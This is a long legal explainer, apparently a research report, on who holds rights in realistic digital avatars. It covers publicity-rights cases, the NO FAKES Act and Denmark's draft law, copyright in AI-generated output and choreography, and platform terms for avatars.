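| Copyright-like (Danish draft) | Everyone, including foreigners | Making a realistic digital imitation public | No rule on sale, and protection lasts 50 years after death | Protected, mainly by removal |

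### Realistic avatars in Band Hero and NCAA Football

American game publishers have a defence that advertisers usually lack, because video games count as protected speech under the First Amendment. Courts therefore have to decide whether a realistic avatar is the publisher's own expression or an unlicensed copy of a person. Many use the transformative-use test, which California's Supreme Court set out in *Comedy III v. Saderup* (2001), a case about an artist who sold T-shirts printed with his charcoal drawing of the Three Stooges.

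Under the transformative use test, a court asks whether the celebrity's likeness is one of the raw materials of a new work or "the very sum and substance of the work in question". The First Amendment protects the work if the artist has added so much that it has become primarily his own expression. In a close case, the court can also consider the work's market value, and if that value doesn't come mainly from the celebrity's fame, the work is probably transformative. Skill alone isn't enough, and the artist who drew the Three Stooges lost despite his skill because the drawing's value came mainly from their fame.

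The rock band No Doubt licensed its likeness for Band Hero, a 2009 game in which players perform songs on controllers shaped like instruments. The members spent a day in a motion-capture studio so that their avatars would look and move like them. The contract allowed the avatars to perform up to three No Doubt songs. Shortly before release, the band learned that players could unlock the avatars and make them perform any of the game's 60 or so songs, alone or in other singers' voices. The band alleged that Activision, the game's publisher, had hired actors to supply the movements for the extra songs.

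In *No Doubt v. Activision* (2011), a California appeals court refused to dismiss the band's claims. The judges found that the avatars were literal recreations of the musicians performing music, the activity that had made them famous. Players could make the avatars perform in outer space, but this changed only the setting, not the likeness. The parties settled in 2012, so no jury decided whether Activision had exceeded its licence. The band also alleged that actors had performed the movements for some songs. If so, the claim over those songs depended on the musicians' appearance rather than their own movements.

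Electronic Arts (EA) had a better argument in its college football games, because users could edit the players. In the 2005 edition of NCAA Football, Arizona State University's virtual quarterback wore the same number as its real quarterback, Sam Keller, and matched him in height, weight, skin tone, hair, facial features, playing style and helmet visor. EA sent questionnaires to the teams' equipment managers to get such details right. It left out the players' names and gave each virtual player a different home town from the real one's.

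Two appeals courts ruled against EA in 2013, each by two votes to one. The Third Circuit decided *Hart v. Electronic Arts*, brought by a former Rutgers quarterback, and the Ninth Circuit decided Keller's case two months later. Both reasoned that the virtual athletes did what the real ones did, in copies of the same stadiums. In *Hart*, the judges added that the game's editing tools didn't protect EA from liability, because otherwise any publisher could escape it by adding a few editing controls to an exact copy.

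The dissenting judges thought the majority should have considered the whole game, including its thousands of players, its commentary and the seasons that users invent, in which one quarterback is plainly raw material. Judge Ambro, dissenting in *Hart*, also worried that the majority's approach penalised realism. This is a serious objection, because a novelist or film-maker can portray a real person accurately without permission. But if including someone in a large enough game counted as transforming their likeness, the right would be weakest against the publishers that copied the most people.

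EA, its licensing partner and the college athletics association later agreed to pay a combined $60 million. EA stopped making the series after 2013, and when it brought college football back in 2024, it offered each athlete $600 and a copy of the game to opt in. Most of these athletes were hardly known outside their own colleges, so this is one of the better examples of publicity rights helping people who aren't stars, though it took a class action and a product that needed thousands of recognisable players at once.

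The type of claim matters too. On the day Keller won, the same three judges ruled against the retired football star Jim Brown, who had sued EA over a similar avatar. Brown's appeal rested on a federal law against false endorsement, under which expressive works have much stronger protection.

A lifelike avatar of the dance teacher that teaches dance would probably fail the transformative-use test, as No Doubt's avatars did. The outcome is harder to predict for an avatar that has her exact face but fights as a soldier, because it copies her likeness literally while doing something new.

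### Characters derived from a real face

The actress Q'orianka Kilcher sued Disney and the director James Cameron, alleging that they used her face to design the main character in the film Avatar. In September 2026 a California federal judge dismissed the suit but allowed her to amend it, according to Law360's *Disney, Cameron Beat Actress' 'Avatar' Likeness Suit, For Now*. The dismissal sets no general rule for characters derived from a real person's face. Avatar generators will make the problem she raised common, because a designer can now start with one person's face and change it by any amount.

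Earlier decisions mostly favour the designer. In *Winter v. DC Comics* (2003), California's Supreme Court ruled against the musicians Johnny and Edgar Winter over two comic-book villains, half human and half worm, who had the musicians' long white hair and pale faces. The comic called the villains the Autumn brothers, so readers were meant to get the reference, but the court found that the comic had turned the musicians into something new.

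In *Kirby v. Sega* (2006), the singer Kierin Kirby claimed that Ulala, a dancing space reporter in a video game, had her look and catchphrase. The California court accepted that the two were similar but found that Ulala's setting, build and dance moves differed enough to defeat the claim. Kirby also had to pay Sega about $608,000 in legal fees. In *Hamilton v. Speight* (2020), the Third Circuit also rejected a claim by Lenwood Hamilton, a former wrestler who said a soldier in the game Gears of War had his likeness. The two had similar skin colour, facial features, builds and voices, but the soldier fought monsters on another planet.

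Kilcher's theory differs from these because it concerns how the character was made as well as how it looks. California's statute covers knowing use of a likeness "in any manner" on or in products, so she has some basis for arguing that using her face in the design is enough to violate it. But publicity law has usually been concerned with what the audience sees. If nobody watching the film would recognise her, it's difficult to say what part of her public identity the studio sold. A right against every use of a source photograph would also cover much ordinary character design, since artists have long worked from pictures of real people.

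Under biometric law, a company that scans a face to build an unrecognisable alien may owe duties because of the scan, even if nobody has a publicity claim over the alien. Recognition should matter most to the publicity claim, and Kilcher's case would be much stronger with evidence that viewers who knew her face recognised it in the character without prompting.

### Build, gait and gesture without a face

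American courts have sometimes protected people whose faces did not appear. In the 1970s, the Ninth Circuit let a racing driver sue over a cigarette advertisement that showed his car, because viewers could tell from its unusual markings who was driving. In *Midler v. Ford* (1988), the same court let Bette Midler sue over an imitation of her singing voice. In *White v. Samsung* (1992), it let the game-show host Vanna White sue over a robot in a blonde wig standing beside a letter board.

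The judges in *White* held that the robot was not White's "likeness" under California's statute, so she could proceed only under the state's broader judge-made right, which protects identity. A Californian whose build or walk appears without her face would probably have to rely on that broader right too, and people in states with only a narrow statute might have no claim. Rijo notes that Judge Alex Kozinski responded to *White* by warning that the right had grown too broad.

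Claims over a single gesture have done badly in court. The saxophonist Leo Pellegrino, whose dancing relies on his unusually outturned feet, sued Epic Games over a dance that Fortnite players could buy and give to any character, alleging that it copied his. In *Pellegrino v. Epic Games* (2020), a federal judge in Pennsylvania dismissed his publicity claims, partly because the characters looked nothing like him and didn't do what he did for a living.

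People claiming rights in their movements may not be helped much by software that can identify them. California's statute treats someone as identifiable from a photograph if a viewer can reasonably recognise them "with the naked eye", which does not describe the classifier that recognised Beat Saber players by their movements. A 1977 experiment with moving points of light is a fairer comparison because it tested human viewers. They did better than chance but usually failed to recognise their own friends, which would be weak evidence that the public could recognise a claimant by movement.

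Context can make an otherwise anonymous avatar identifiable. Keller's virtual double had no name, and its height, weight and playing style would each have fitted hundreds of quarterbacks, but combined with a team and a shirt number they identified him. An anonymous grey figure with the dance teacher's build and walk probably carries no protected likeness in a public virtual world. If her old studio used the same figure to teach her Tuesday class, her students might recognise her at once, and her claim would be much stronger.

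### The NO FAKES Act

Congress has been considering a national right that would cover everyone. The 2026 version is Senate bill S. 4591 and House bill H.R. 8915. Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* (2026) counts it as the proposal's fourth appearance in about three years, which is why bill numbers differ between accounts. H.R. 2794, for example, was the 2025 House bill. The terms below come from the committee's amended text of June 24, 2026, in the U.S. Congress' *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026).

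The bill defines a digital replica as a new and "highly realistic" representation, made by computer, that people can readily identify as a particular person's voice or visual likeness, whether that person is living or dead. The replica must appear in a recording, image or transmission in which the person did not perform, or in a version of a real performance whose "fundamental character" has been materially changed.

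Under this definition, a cartoon of the dance teacher is not a replica. A faceless figure that moves with her gait is not one either, unless viewers could readily identify her visual likeness from it. A lifelike avatar of her is a replica when a substitute teacher controls it, but it might not be when she controls it herself, because she could then be said to have actually performed.

Each person would have a property right to authorise replicas. The right could not be transferred outright during the person's life, even in bankruptcy, but the person could license it, exclusively or not. A licence from a living adult would last at most ten years. The person would have to sign it, and it would have to include a reasonably specific description of the intended uses, similar to the requirement in California's AB 2602. For a child, the limit would be five years, a court would have to approve the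 licence, and it would end when the child turned 18. Union agreements that address replicas would be exempt from all these limits.

It's unclear how the rules would apply to an ordinary user who taps a button to publish her own realistic avatar. If tapping the button counts as granting a licence, a platform would need a court's approval for each realistic avatar it makes of a child, which the drafters presumably did not intend.

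The right continues for ten years after death. Heirs can renew it five years at a time, up to 70 years, if they show recent authorised public use. A recording or film still on sale counts if the person is readily identifiable in it. The heirs of singers and actors could therefore renew the right for decades with little effort, while most other people's rights would lapse after ten years.

The bill would hold liable anyone who knowingly makes an unauthorised replica available to the public, though a person or company that isn't an online service can avoid liability by removing the replica promptly on learning of it. It wouldn't cover making a replica in private. The bill would also hold companies liable for tools that are designed mainly to copy "a specifically identified individual" without permission, have little other commercial use, or are marketed for that purpose. It probably wouldn't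 cover a general-purpose generator that accepts anyone's photograph, which is the kind of tool a stranger would be most likely to use.

An individual who breaks the rules would owe $5,000 per work. A company that isn't an online service would owe $25,000 per work, as would an online service that has made a good-faith effort to comply. An online service that hasn't made that effort would owe $5,000 for each copy, display or transmission, up to $750,000 per work. The injured person could instead claim actual damages and profits if those came to more.

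To get a replica removed, the depicted person must send the platform a signed notice that identifies her and the material, and states her good-faith belief that the use is unauthorised and that no exception applies. The platform must then remove the material as soon as feasible. Services that mainly host users' uploads, expressly including virtual-reality environments, must also remove later uploads that match the file's digital fingerprint. Because the fingerprint identifies only one piece of material, she may have to send a new notice each day if somebody makes her avatar say something different each day.

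The committee's version of the bill no longer treats material as user-uploaded if it is part of a video game and a player generated or customised it. The owner of a game full of lifelike characters built by players would therefore probably not have to search for matching copies. The bill doesn't define "video game", and the owner of a social virtual world would benefit from calling it one.

Exceptions cover news, documentaries, biographical works, commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire, parody and fleeting uses. None applies to sexually explicit replicas. A documentary loses its exception if it falsely suggests that the person took part. Labelling a replica as AI-generated is not a defence.

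The amended text also excuses a purely coincidental resemblance to someone who either lacks public recognition or has a likeness with no commercial value. This is reasonable when a generator happens to produce an ordinary person's face. But it allows a defence against unknown people that isn't available against celebrities, and an unknown person usually can't find out where the face came from.

### The free-speech dispute

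The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill by voice vote on June 18, 2026. According to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026), four senators from both parties had concerns, mostly about free speech. Mike Lee, a Republican, feared the bill would discourage lawful expression. NetChoice, a technology industry group, argued that the penalties would lead platforms to remove too much content and that the counter-notice system was unworkable.

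Chris Coons, the bill's Democratic sponsor, called it a "real compromise" and said that every American should be able to decide how others use their voice and likeness. The sponsors point to the exceptions and to the counter-notice, which lets a user contest a removal. The bill also has a penalty for false notices. Anyone who knowingly sends one would owe at least $25,000, and a sender who didn't consider the exceptions in good faith would be treated as having acted knowingly. A platform that reasonably believed the material wasn't a replica would owe only actual damages.

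NetChoice is right about the counter-notice, at least. The person complaining can sign electronically, but the user whose video was removed needs a physical signature, witnessed in person by a notary, and must make a statement under penalty of perjury. Even then, the platform may choose not to restore the video, and if it does, it must wait at least 14 days. A satirist who posts a fake speech by a candidate a week before an election could have a perfect defence and still have the video kept offline until after the vote. Letting users sign electronically and requiring faster restoration would meet much of this objection without weakening the right itself.

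NetChoice also complained that the bill would not create a uniform national standard. Senator Blackburn's office, in *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act*, describes the bill as overriding future state laws on replicas. But the bill preserves state digital-replica claims that existed on January 2, 2025, along with state statutes on sexual and election-related replicas, so companies would still face different rules in different states.

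On September 30, the Republican senator Ted Cruz single-handedly blocked the bill on the Senate floor (Raw Story, *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor*, 2026). Cruz was among the four who had raised concerns in committee. If the bill does not pass before this Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Denmark's proposed right

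The Danish proposal is shorter and covers less. Section 73a of the *Draft act amending the Copyright Act* prohibits making realistic digitally generated imitations of a person's "personal physical characteristics" available to the public without that person's consent. A separate section protects performers and artists against realistic imitations of their performances. Protection lasts 50 years after the year of death.

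The ministry gives appearance and voice as examples of physical characteristics but does not limit the term to them. A distinctive walk could arguably qualify if the imitation was realistic and people could tell whose walk it was. Caricature, satire, parody and social criticism are exempt, unless the imitation is misinformation that could seriously endanger someone else's rights or essential interests.

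Danish law already lets people object to the use of their picture in marketing, and improperly manipulating someone's appearance can be a crime. The ministry mainly wants a clear rule that people can cite to platforms, because the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to deal with illegal content once notified of it. The draft adds section 73a to the Copyright Act's provision on removing infringing material, but adds only the performers' section to the provision on compensation. An ordinary Dane could therefore get an imitation taken down but would probably have to seek compensation under other laws.

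Sources give different start dates for Denmark's proposed deepfake rules because they describe two bills. The first, drafted after a cross-party agreement in June 2025, was due to take effect on July 1, 2026. The European Commission IP Helpdesk's *Denmark's proposed copyright rules on deepfakes* (2026) still gave that date on June 1 and noted that the Commission had sent comments in February. July 1 passed without the draft becoming law. In October the government introduced a new bill, which also allows satire, according to Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people’s faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026). The culture minister, Zenia Stampe, hoped it would take effect at the turn of the year, B.T. reported in *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026).

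*Denmark's unique deepfake law* (Olson, 2026), a sponsored article by a Danish lawyer, already calls the right a law in its headline. A headline is poor evidence that parliament has voted, and without a record of adoption it is safer to treat the right as a proposal.

Other European countries have mostly used criminal law. According to the European Commission IP Helpdesk, France punishes the distribution of AI-generated images or words of a person without their consent if it is neither obvious nor stated that the content is artificial. A clear label can therefore defeat that charge, though it would make no difference to a claim under the NO FAKES Act.

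### Selling a likeness, or signing it away

The argument for a transferable right goes back to Haelan Laboratories v. Topps Chewing Gum (1953). A company will pay more to use a person's likeness if it can stop its rivals from using it, so people can charge more if they can grant exclusive rights. A buyer such as a record label may also have the money to sue when the performer doesn't. And if the right ends at death, a family can't use it to stop a company from selling products with an avatar of a dead parent.

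The objection to making publicity rights transferable is that people can then lose them. Jennifer Rothman, an American law professor, argues in *The Inalienable Right of Publicity* (2012) that a transfer can leave someone else in control of a person's identity. A young actor might sell her rights in exchange for a first job and, ten years later, need permission to appear as herself. Creditors might also seek these rights if the law treats them as ordinary property. In 2006, Fred Goldman asked a California judge for O. J. Simpson's publicity rights to help pay a court award over the killing of Goldman's son. The judge refused.

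The NO FAKES Act would let people earn money by licensing their likeness but bar them from transferring the right to it during their lifetime. An actor couldn't sell the right, and a creditor couldn't claim it. An exclusive licence could still take away much of the same control, though. It could last ten years, which could be most of a dancer's career, and the bill doesn't forbid renewal. The bill also gives the person no right to withdraw early and doesn't require them to have a lawyer. After the licence expires, a studio could keep using replicas in finished works if it kept to the licence's terms.

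The Danish draft applies the Copyright Act's rules on transfer and inheritance to the performers' right, but not to the general right in a person's features. This seems sensible, since performers are most likely to have a buyer and an agent. Most other people would encounter a transfer clause in a platform's terms of service, without any offer of payment. Under the general right, a dance teacher could still license her avatar to teach particular classes for a particular studio. She could not sell every future use at once, but she is unlikely ever to be offered a fair price for that.

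## Who owns the avatar file and the recorded movements

The dance teacher could keep every right in her likeness and still be unable to copy, move or delete the avatar that shows it, because the avatar is also a file that someone's software made and that usually sits on a company's servers. People who say they own an avatar may mean any of five things.

| Kind of ownership | Who usually has it | What it leaves open for the depicted person |
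|---|---|---|
| Copyright in the design | Whoever made the creative choices, if a human made any | The copyright owner may still need her permission to use her face commercially |
| Rights in the recording | Whoever filmed her, or their employer | Appearing in a recording doesn't make her its owner |
| A licence from the platform | The user, for as long as the platform allows | The contract binds the user and the platform, and she may be neither |
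| Possession of an account or token | Whoever has the password or key | That person may be a stranger to her |
| Control over what the figure does | The operator | Being able to make the figure speak is different from having permission |

Five parties could each hold rights in one avatar or have control over it. An artist might own the copyright in the costume and a colleague the copyright in the video, while the studio holds a licence, its office manager has the password, and a substitute teacher operates the avatar. Each could truthfully claim some ownership and still need the consent of the teacher the avatar depicts to put it in an advertisement. Her publicity or personality rights may let her stop that advertisement, but they don't entitle her to an editable copy of the file.

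### Copyright in output made mainly by AI

US copyright requires a human author. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, tested this with *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, a picture he said an AI system called the Creativity Machine had made on its own. The Copyright Office refused to register it, and the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the refusal in March 2025. The Supreme Court turned down Thaler's appeal without comment on March 2, 2026 (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*).

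According to Knobbe Martens' *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, the case left works created entirely by autonomous AI "categorically ineligible" for copyright. The judges didn't have to decide how much human input would be enough, because Thaler disclaimed any human role in making the picture. The Supreme Court can still consider the human authorship requirement in a later case, according to Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted* (2026).

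Most avatars involve at least some human input, and the best guide for those is the U.S. Copyright Office's January 2025 report on AI output, whose conclusions appear in *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025). Copyright can cover AI output only where a human author "has determined sufficient expressive elements". A person can meet this test by supplying their own work, if it remains perceptible in the output, or by creatively arranging or modifying what the AI made.

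The Copyright Office concludes that prompts alone don't meet the human authorship requirement for copyright with current tools, however often the user revises them. It compares revising a prompt to rolling the dice again, since the user gets more results to choose from but no more control over what each one contains. It accepts that tools offering finer control might change this conclusion.

The artist Jason Allen is challenging that view in a Colorado federal court over a prize-winning picture made with the image generator Midjourney. Allen argues that using AI is like using a camera, according to Law360's *Allen v. Perlmutter*. In the U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), filed on January 16, the government asked the judge to decide the case in its favour without a trial. Law360 lists no ruling after that filing. If Allen wins,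 people who design avatars through many rounds of prompting will have a much better claim to copyright.

### An automatic scan and an artist's rework

Two of the Office's decisions suggest how it would treat a video that a user gives a generator in addition to a prompt. Kris Kashtanova drew a masked face with roses and had an AI system turn the drawing into a photorealistic image. The Office registered the drawing as it appeared in the result, including the outline of the mask and the arrangement of the stems, but not the AI's contributions, such as the realistic lips and the lighting. In the other case, the applicant had asked an AI system to redo a photograph in the style of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*. The Office refused registration, partly because the original photograph was no longer clearly visible.

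Whoever films the dance teacher may have copyright in the video, based on choices such as the camera angle, the lighting and her pose. An avatar generator removes most of these choices, because the figure has to take new poses under new lighting. The avatar keeps mainly her face and build, which nobody authored. An avatar generated automatically from a scan therefore probably has little or no copyright protection in the United States.

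Doing the work by hand wouldn't necessarily secure copyright. In *Meshwerks v. Toyota* (2008), a company measured Toyota's vehicles and spent 80 to 100 hours building an accurate digital model of each. A federal appeals court found no copyright in the models because they showed the vehicles as they were and added nothing original. A faithful body scan has the same problem, since it shows the person as they are.

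An artist who reworks the teacher's avatar has a stronger copyright claim. If the artist paints an embroidered coat and invents a silver hairstyle, copyright can protect both, but not the generated figure underneath. Narrowing the jaw to match a measurement would add little protection. Resemblance alone doesn't defeat the artist's claim, because a painter can have copyright in an accurate portrait through choices about expression, light and colour. But an artist who departs further from the scan will usually have more to protect, and the teacher's likeness claim gets weaker.

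Even if an avatar has no copyright, a company can control it by keeping the file on its servers and making users agree to a contract. But if the file leaks, a stranger who never accepted the contract may be able to copy it without infringing copyright. The depicted person might then be the only one with a good claim against the stranger.

The United Kingdom treats works with no human author differently. Under the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, the author of a computer-generated work is the person who makes "the arrangements necessary" for its creation, and protection lasts 50 years. An automatically generated avatar might therefore have a copyright owner in the United Kingdom but not in the United States.

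It's less clear who that owner would be. The teacher arranged the scan, but the platform built and runs the generator. In *Nova Productions v. Mazooma Games* (2006), an English judge held that the on-screen images in a pool game belonged to the person who designed and programmed it, because the player had contributed no artistic skill. That reasoning favours the platform. British courts have hardly used the rule, and a government consultation that opened in December 2024 considered abolishing it.

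### Whether anyone can own a movement

Copyright doesn't cover a pose, or a person's gait, which is a habit that no one composed. US copyright does protect a choreographic work once someone has recorded it or written it down, but the Copyright Office doesn't register individual steps or simple social dances.

*Hanagami v. Epic Games* is the leading case on how much of a dance must be copied to infringe copyright. Kyle Hanagami, a choreographer, posted a routine to Charlie Puth's song "How Long" on YouTube. Epic later sold a Fortnite emote, an animation that players buy for their characters to perform. According to *Ninth Circuit Revives Choreography Copyright Claims Over Fortnite Emotes* (2023), on Eric Goldman's blog, the routine had 96 counts, which five sets of dancers repeated, and the emote had 16. Hanagami claimed that Epic had copied four counts of his routine, which is about 4% of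 the routine but a quarter of the emote.

The trial judge dismissed the case, treating the dance as a series of unprotectable poses and the copied part as too short. The Ninth Circuit reversed this in November 2023. Justia's *Kyle Hanagami v. Epic Games, Inc., et al* (2023) summarises the court's analogy with music, where single elements are free to use but a composer's selection and arrangement can be protected. In dance, those elements include transitions, timing, pauses, repetition and the use of space. Arnold & Porter's *Hanagami v. Epic Games* (2023) quotes the judges as writing that footwork and the movement of the limbs, hands and head "cannot be captured by reviewing static poses".

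In stored motion data, the list of joint rotations for one frame records only a pose, but a minute of these lists preserves the timing, the transitions and most of the limb movement. If a platform deletes the video of a dance teacher's class but keeps the motion data, it may still have a copy of her choreography. The copy would be less complete in some formats, such as SMPL's pose list, which leaves out her fingers and her path across the floor.

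The Ninth Circuit decided only that Hanagami's claim was plausible and left open whether the routine deserved broad or thin protection. The parties resolved the case in February 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *Epic Games Resolves Choreographer Suit Over Fortnite Dance Move* (2024), so no court ruled on whether Epic had infringed.

The risk of a legal claim seems to have encouraged some companies to pay. Tubefilter's *A TikToker is suing Roblox for stealing her Charli XCX dance* (2025) reports that Fortnite licensed Kelley Heyer's dance to the Charli XCX song "Apple" and began selling it in December 2024. Heyer sued Roblox over its own emote of the dance. PC Gamer's *Lawsuit over Roblox emote of Charli XCX Apple dance is 'amicably resolved'* reports that this case also ended by agreement.

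Dancers have had less success with other kinds of claims. Frankfurt Kurnit's *May I Have This Dance* describes a suit against Epic over the Running Man Challenge, a dance that the plaintiffs said they had "created, named, and/or popularized". They sued under the right of publicity and unfair competition law as well as copyright. A federal judge in Maryland dismissed the case in 2020, holding that federal copyright law displaced the state-law claims because they were really about copying a dance. State-law claims can therefore fail even when a routine is too simple for copyright protection, if it still counts as the kind of work copyright law governs.

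Even if a routine qualifies for copyright, the dancer may not own it. In 2004 a federal appeals court held that many of Martha Graham's dances belonged to the dance centre that had employed her. A studio could make the same argument about routines the teacher composed as part of her job.

In a recorded performance, the teacher may be dancing someone else's choreography in a video that belongs to a third person. Her own contribution is how she dances it, and US law gives her very little protection for that. In *Garcia v. Google* (2015), the Ninth Circuit rejected an actress's claim to a separate copyright in her five-second performance in a film. A federal rule against recording live performances without permission covers only music. It is also hard to claim ownership of motion data, because copyright doesn't protect measured facts or the labour of collecting them.

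British law gives performers, including dancers, a right to control recordings of their live performances and copies of those recordings. Its definition of a film might be broad enough to include motion data, since software can turn the data into moving images, but this is untested. The right covers only the recorded performance. A substitute who dances the same steps, or a generator that produces new gestures in the teacher's manner, does not copy her recording. The performers' section of the Danish draft would also cover realistic imitations.

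### What platforms promise, and what they keep

For an ordinary user, the platform's terms usually matter more than the law discussed above. Meta (2025) sets out the rules for Meta Avatars, which users assemble from menus or generate from a selfie. Most of the VIVERSE column below is based on VIVERSE (2025), an announcement summarising the updated terms of the virtual-world platform run by the headset maker HTC.

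| | Meta Avatars | VIVERSE |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Meta or its licensors own "any and all Meta Avatars", and the user assigns any rights to Meta | "you keep ownership of everything you create or upload" |
| Company's licence | Covers the user's "image, likeness and other personal characteristics", including for marketing | Only what it needs "to host and display your content", with marketing by opt-in |
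| AI training | The avatar terms refer users to a separate generative AI privacy notice | None "unless you explicitly opt in" |
| Export and transfer | The user may not "transfer, sell, gift, exchange, share" generated avatars | Users may reuse 3D scenes made with its Scene Lab tool as they see fit |
| Closure | Meta may end access "for any or no reason" | The announcement gives no rule |

Under Meta's terms, Meta owns the avatar but has only a non-exclusive licence to the user's likeness as captured in uploaded photos and videos. That licence ends when Meta deletes the upload. For many American users of AutoGen, Meta deletes it within two weeks of their choosing an avatar, so the licence may end while the avatar is still in use.

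Meta deals with this gap by having users agree that the avatar "will not, and is not intended to, reflect your Persona". That claim is plausible for a cartoon with stock eyes and hair, but it would be hard to defend for a photorealistic avatar, whose purpose is to look like the user. The terms also contain a fallback licence to any rights the user has in the avatar, and this one is irrevocable. A court might have to decide whether that licence covers likeness rights.

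If a user deletes the account that first created the avatar, the avatar may remain available through other accounts that the user has linked, but items acquired from Meta or its licensors, such as digital clothing, disappear. Meta claims less ownership in some products than in others. In the terms for its own Quest games, Meta says it does "not claim any ownership rights" in user content.

VIVERSE's terms are more generous. The company tells customers of its Object AI tool that they own the 3D models they generate from text or images. But a platform can't create copyright by promising ownership. In the United States, the promise may only mean that VIVERSE won't claim the model. If the model has no human author, the customer may have no copyright to enforce against others who copy it.

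The company also distinguishes generation from reconstruction, which it describes as rebuilding what the camera recorded without inventing details. That description is fair for a scene filmed from many angles, but not for the avatar methods that start from a single photograph, because they have to invent what the person's back looks like.

Exporting an avatar only partly protects a user from a platform's decisions. Ready Player Me let users make an avatar once and take it to other services, including the social world VRChat. But its terms gave it "the right to retain the created Avatar in our server", so it could keep a copy after a user exported the avatar. The terms also warned that other sites' terms would apply to exported copies. Road to VR's *Netflix Acquires XR Avatar Startup Ready Player Me* reports that the company planned to take avatar creation offline from January 31, 2026. Users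 with exported files were better placed than those who relied on the service, but they still needed another platform that would accept the format.

Users can also lose items they paid for. When the social game Rec Room closed, it ended every licence to use its in-game currency on June 1, 2026. Its *Terms of Service* describes what buyers had received as a "limited and revocable license".

In the EU, the teacher can ask for a copy of her personal data whatever the terms say about ownership. The GDPR's right to receive data in a reusable format is narrower. It covers data that she provided. Regulators read this to include data observed while she used the service, but not data the company derived from it. Her video and perhaps the raw tracking data should qualify, but a generated avatar that is ready to animate probably wouldn't.

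### How depicted people and performers see it

People can feel that an avatar is theirs without having any of these rights. *I just embodied you* (2024) describes three focus groups with a total of nine people whose photorealistic avatars had been made for research experiments. The researchers used hypothetical scenarios to ask participants how they felt about their avatars when not using them. The main themes were a desire for control over the avatar, a sense that its identity was entangled with their own, and feelings towards it. The researchers recommend that ethics procedures give people more transparency, access and control, and ask more carefully for consent.

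A study of nine people who volunteered for avatar research can't show how common these feelings are among the public, and the researchers discuss limits on generalising. The study is more useful as a warning to laboratories that a participant who signs a form for one experiment may not think of the avatar as the laboratory's property afterwards.

Livestreamers who perform through animated characters, known as VTubers, have a different problem because the picture usually shows an invented character rather than the performer's face, while the voice and movements are the performer's own. Agencies such as Hololive and Nijisanji audition performers and supply the branding. In *Entertainers Between Real and Virtual*, Yin, Shen and Xiao (2025) interviewed 21 regular viewers, aged about 21 on average. The viewers saw the performer and the character as separate identities that blend. The performer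 gave them a sense of intimacy and authenticity, and the character offered escapism and continuity.

This helps explain why viewers object when a company treats the performer as replaceable. In 2019 the company behind Kizuna Ai, the character who made VTubing famous, drew a strong backlash when it began using several voice actors for her. In February 2024 Nijisanji ended its contract with the performer of Selen Tatsuki. The agency kept the character, and the performer returned as another character, Dokibird, with many of the same viewers.

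Contracts can also let performers keep their characters, as they did at VShojo, an American agency. Ironmouse, its best-known performer, kept her character when she left in July 2025 after accusing the agency of withholding money. VTubers usually have no claim based on facial likeness, so a contract clause giving them the character may matter more to them than anything in publicity law.

### Whether blockchain ownership gives users control

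Some proposals would replace reliance on a platform with a blockchain, a shared ledger that is stored on many computers and very hard to alter. In *Blockchain for avatar data governance*, Menéndez González (2024) proposes using blockchain to safeguard privacy in hyper-realistic avatars and to help move them between virtual worlds, because it is decentralised, unchangeable and transparent. Meta funds the university chair that published the paper, and the paper states that the work is independent.

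In the commercial version, a buyer gets a non-fungible token (NFT), a unique ledger entry that only the holder of a secret key can transfer. The buyer controls the token, but the avatar file is usually stored elsewhere, and anyone who can open it can copy it. Holding the token doesn't by itself transfer copyright, which in the United States requires a signed document. It also doesn't give the buyer the depicted person's permission. If a thief uses the key to take the token, the ledger will show the thief as the holder.

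A token also needs a platform that recognises it. VIVERSE stopped letting users create, buy, sell or list NFTs on its service when its new terms took effect in November 2025. An existing token could remain on its ledger after such a change, but its owner would have one fewer place to trade it.

Claims that blockchain gives users control are therefore accurate for the token but mostly wrong for the avatar. A ledger would be more useful for the consent logs that Smith and colleagues propose, because it would make it harder for the studio to backdate the teacher's permission.

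### A friend's scan, an artist's edit and a sale

A teacher lets her flatmate scan her for a game they play together. The flatmate generates a lifelike avatar and sends it to an artist, who adds an embroidered coat and silver hair. The artist then sells the file to a student without anyone asking the teacher about the sale.

**The flatmate** can use the avatar in the game, as the scanned woman agreed, if the platform allows scans of other people. Meta's avatar terms don't, because they require users to upload only their own likeness. The flatmate probably owns the copyright in the photographs but little or none in the generated figure. Making the scan doesn't give the flatmate any right to license the woman's face to the artist or anyone else.

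**The artist** can stop others from copying the coat and the hairstyle, and can sell both on a different figure. Selling them on the teacher's recognisable body is risky, however long the artist worked on the file, because it uses her likeness in a product without her consent.

**The student** gets only the rights that the sale contract grants and the artist was entitled to give. Under one independent seller's *Terms and Conditions*, which are probably typical, products are "licensed, not sold", and the buyer may edit an avatar and stream with it but may not resell or share it. Under terms like these, the student could load the file and change the coat's colour, but couldn't safely use the avatar to advertise dance classes, because the artist had no permission from the teacher to pass on. An honest buyer might have a defence under California's publicity statute, which covers only knowing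 use, but that defence would be hard to rely on after the teacher complained.

The teacher can object to the sale and to commercial uses of her likeness, and in the EU she can ask the platform and the artist to erase her data. She can't claim the coat. If she wants to teach with the new version, she'll need a licence from the artist, even though the avatar has her face. If the file includes her Tuesday routine as an animation, the student also needs permission for the choreography from her or from the studio that employed her when she composed it.

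## Hiding identity in an avatar's movement and appearance

Rights in a likeness or an avatar file mostly help after someone has recognised the person depicted. Privacy software tries to prevent that recognition by changing the movement data or the face before other people receive them. Several methods make identification much harder, but they are usually less effective when the attacker knows which method is in use.

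### Where protection can act

A privacy method can act on the body before any sensor records it, on the live stream, or on stored recordings. The later it acts, the more people have already received the original data.

| Where it acts | Example | Who still gets the original data |
|---|---|---|
| Before sensing | Shoes that change a person's walk, or a cover over the eye-tracking cameras | Nobody |
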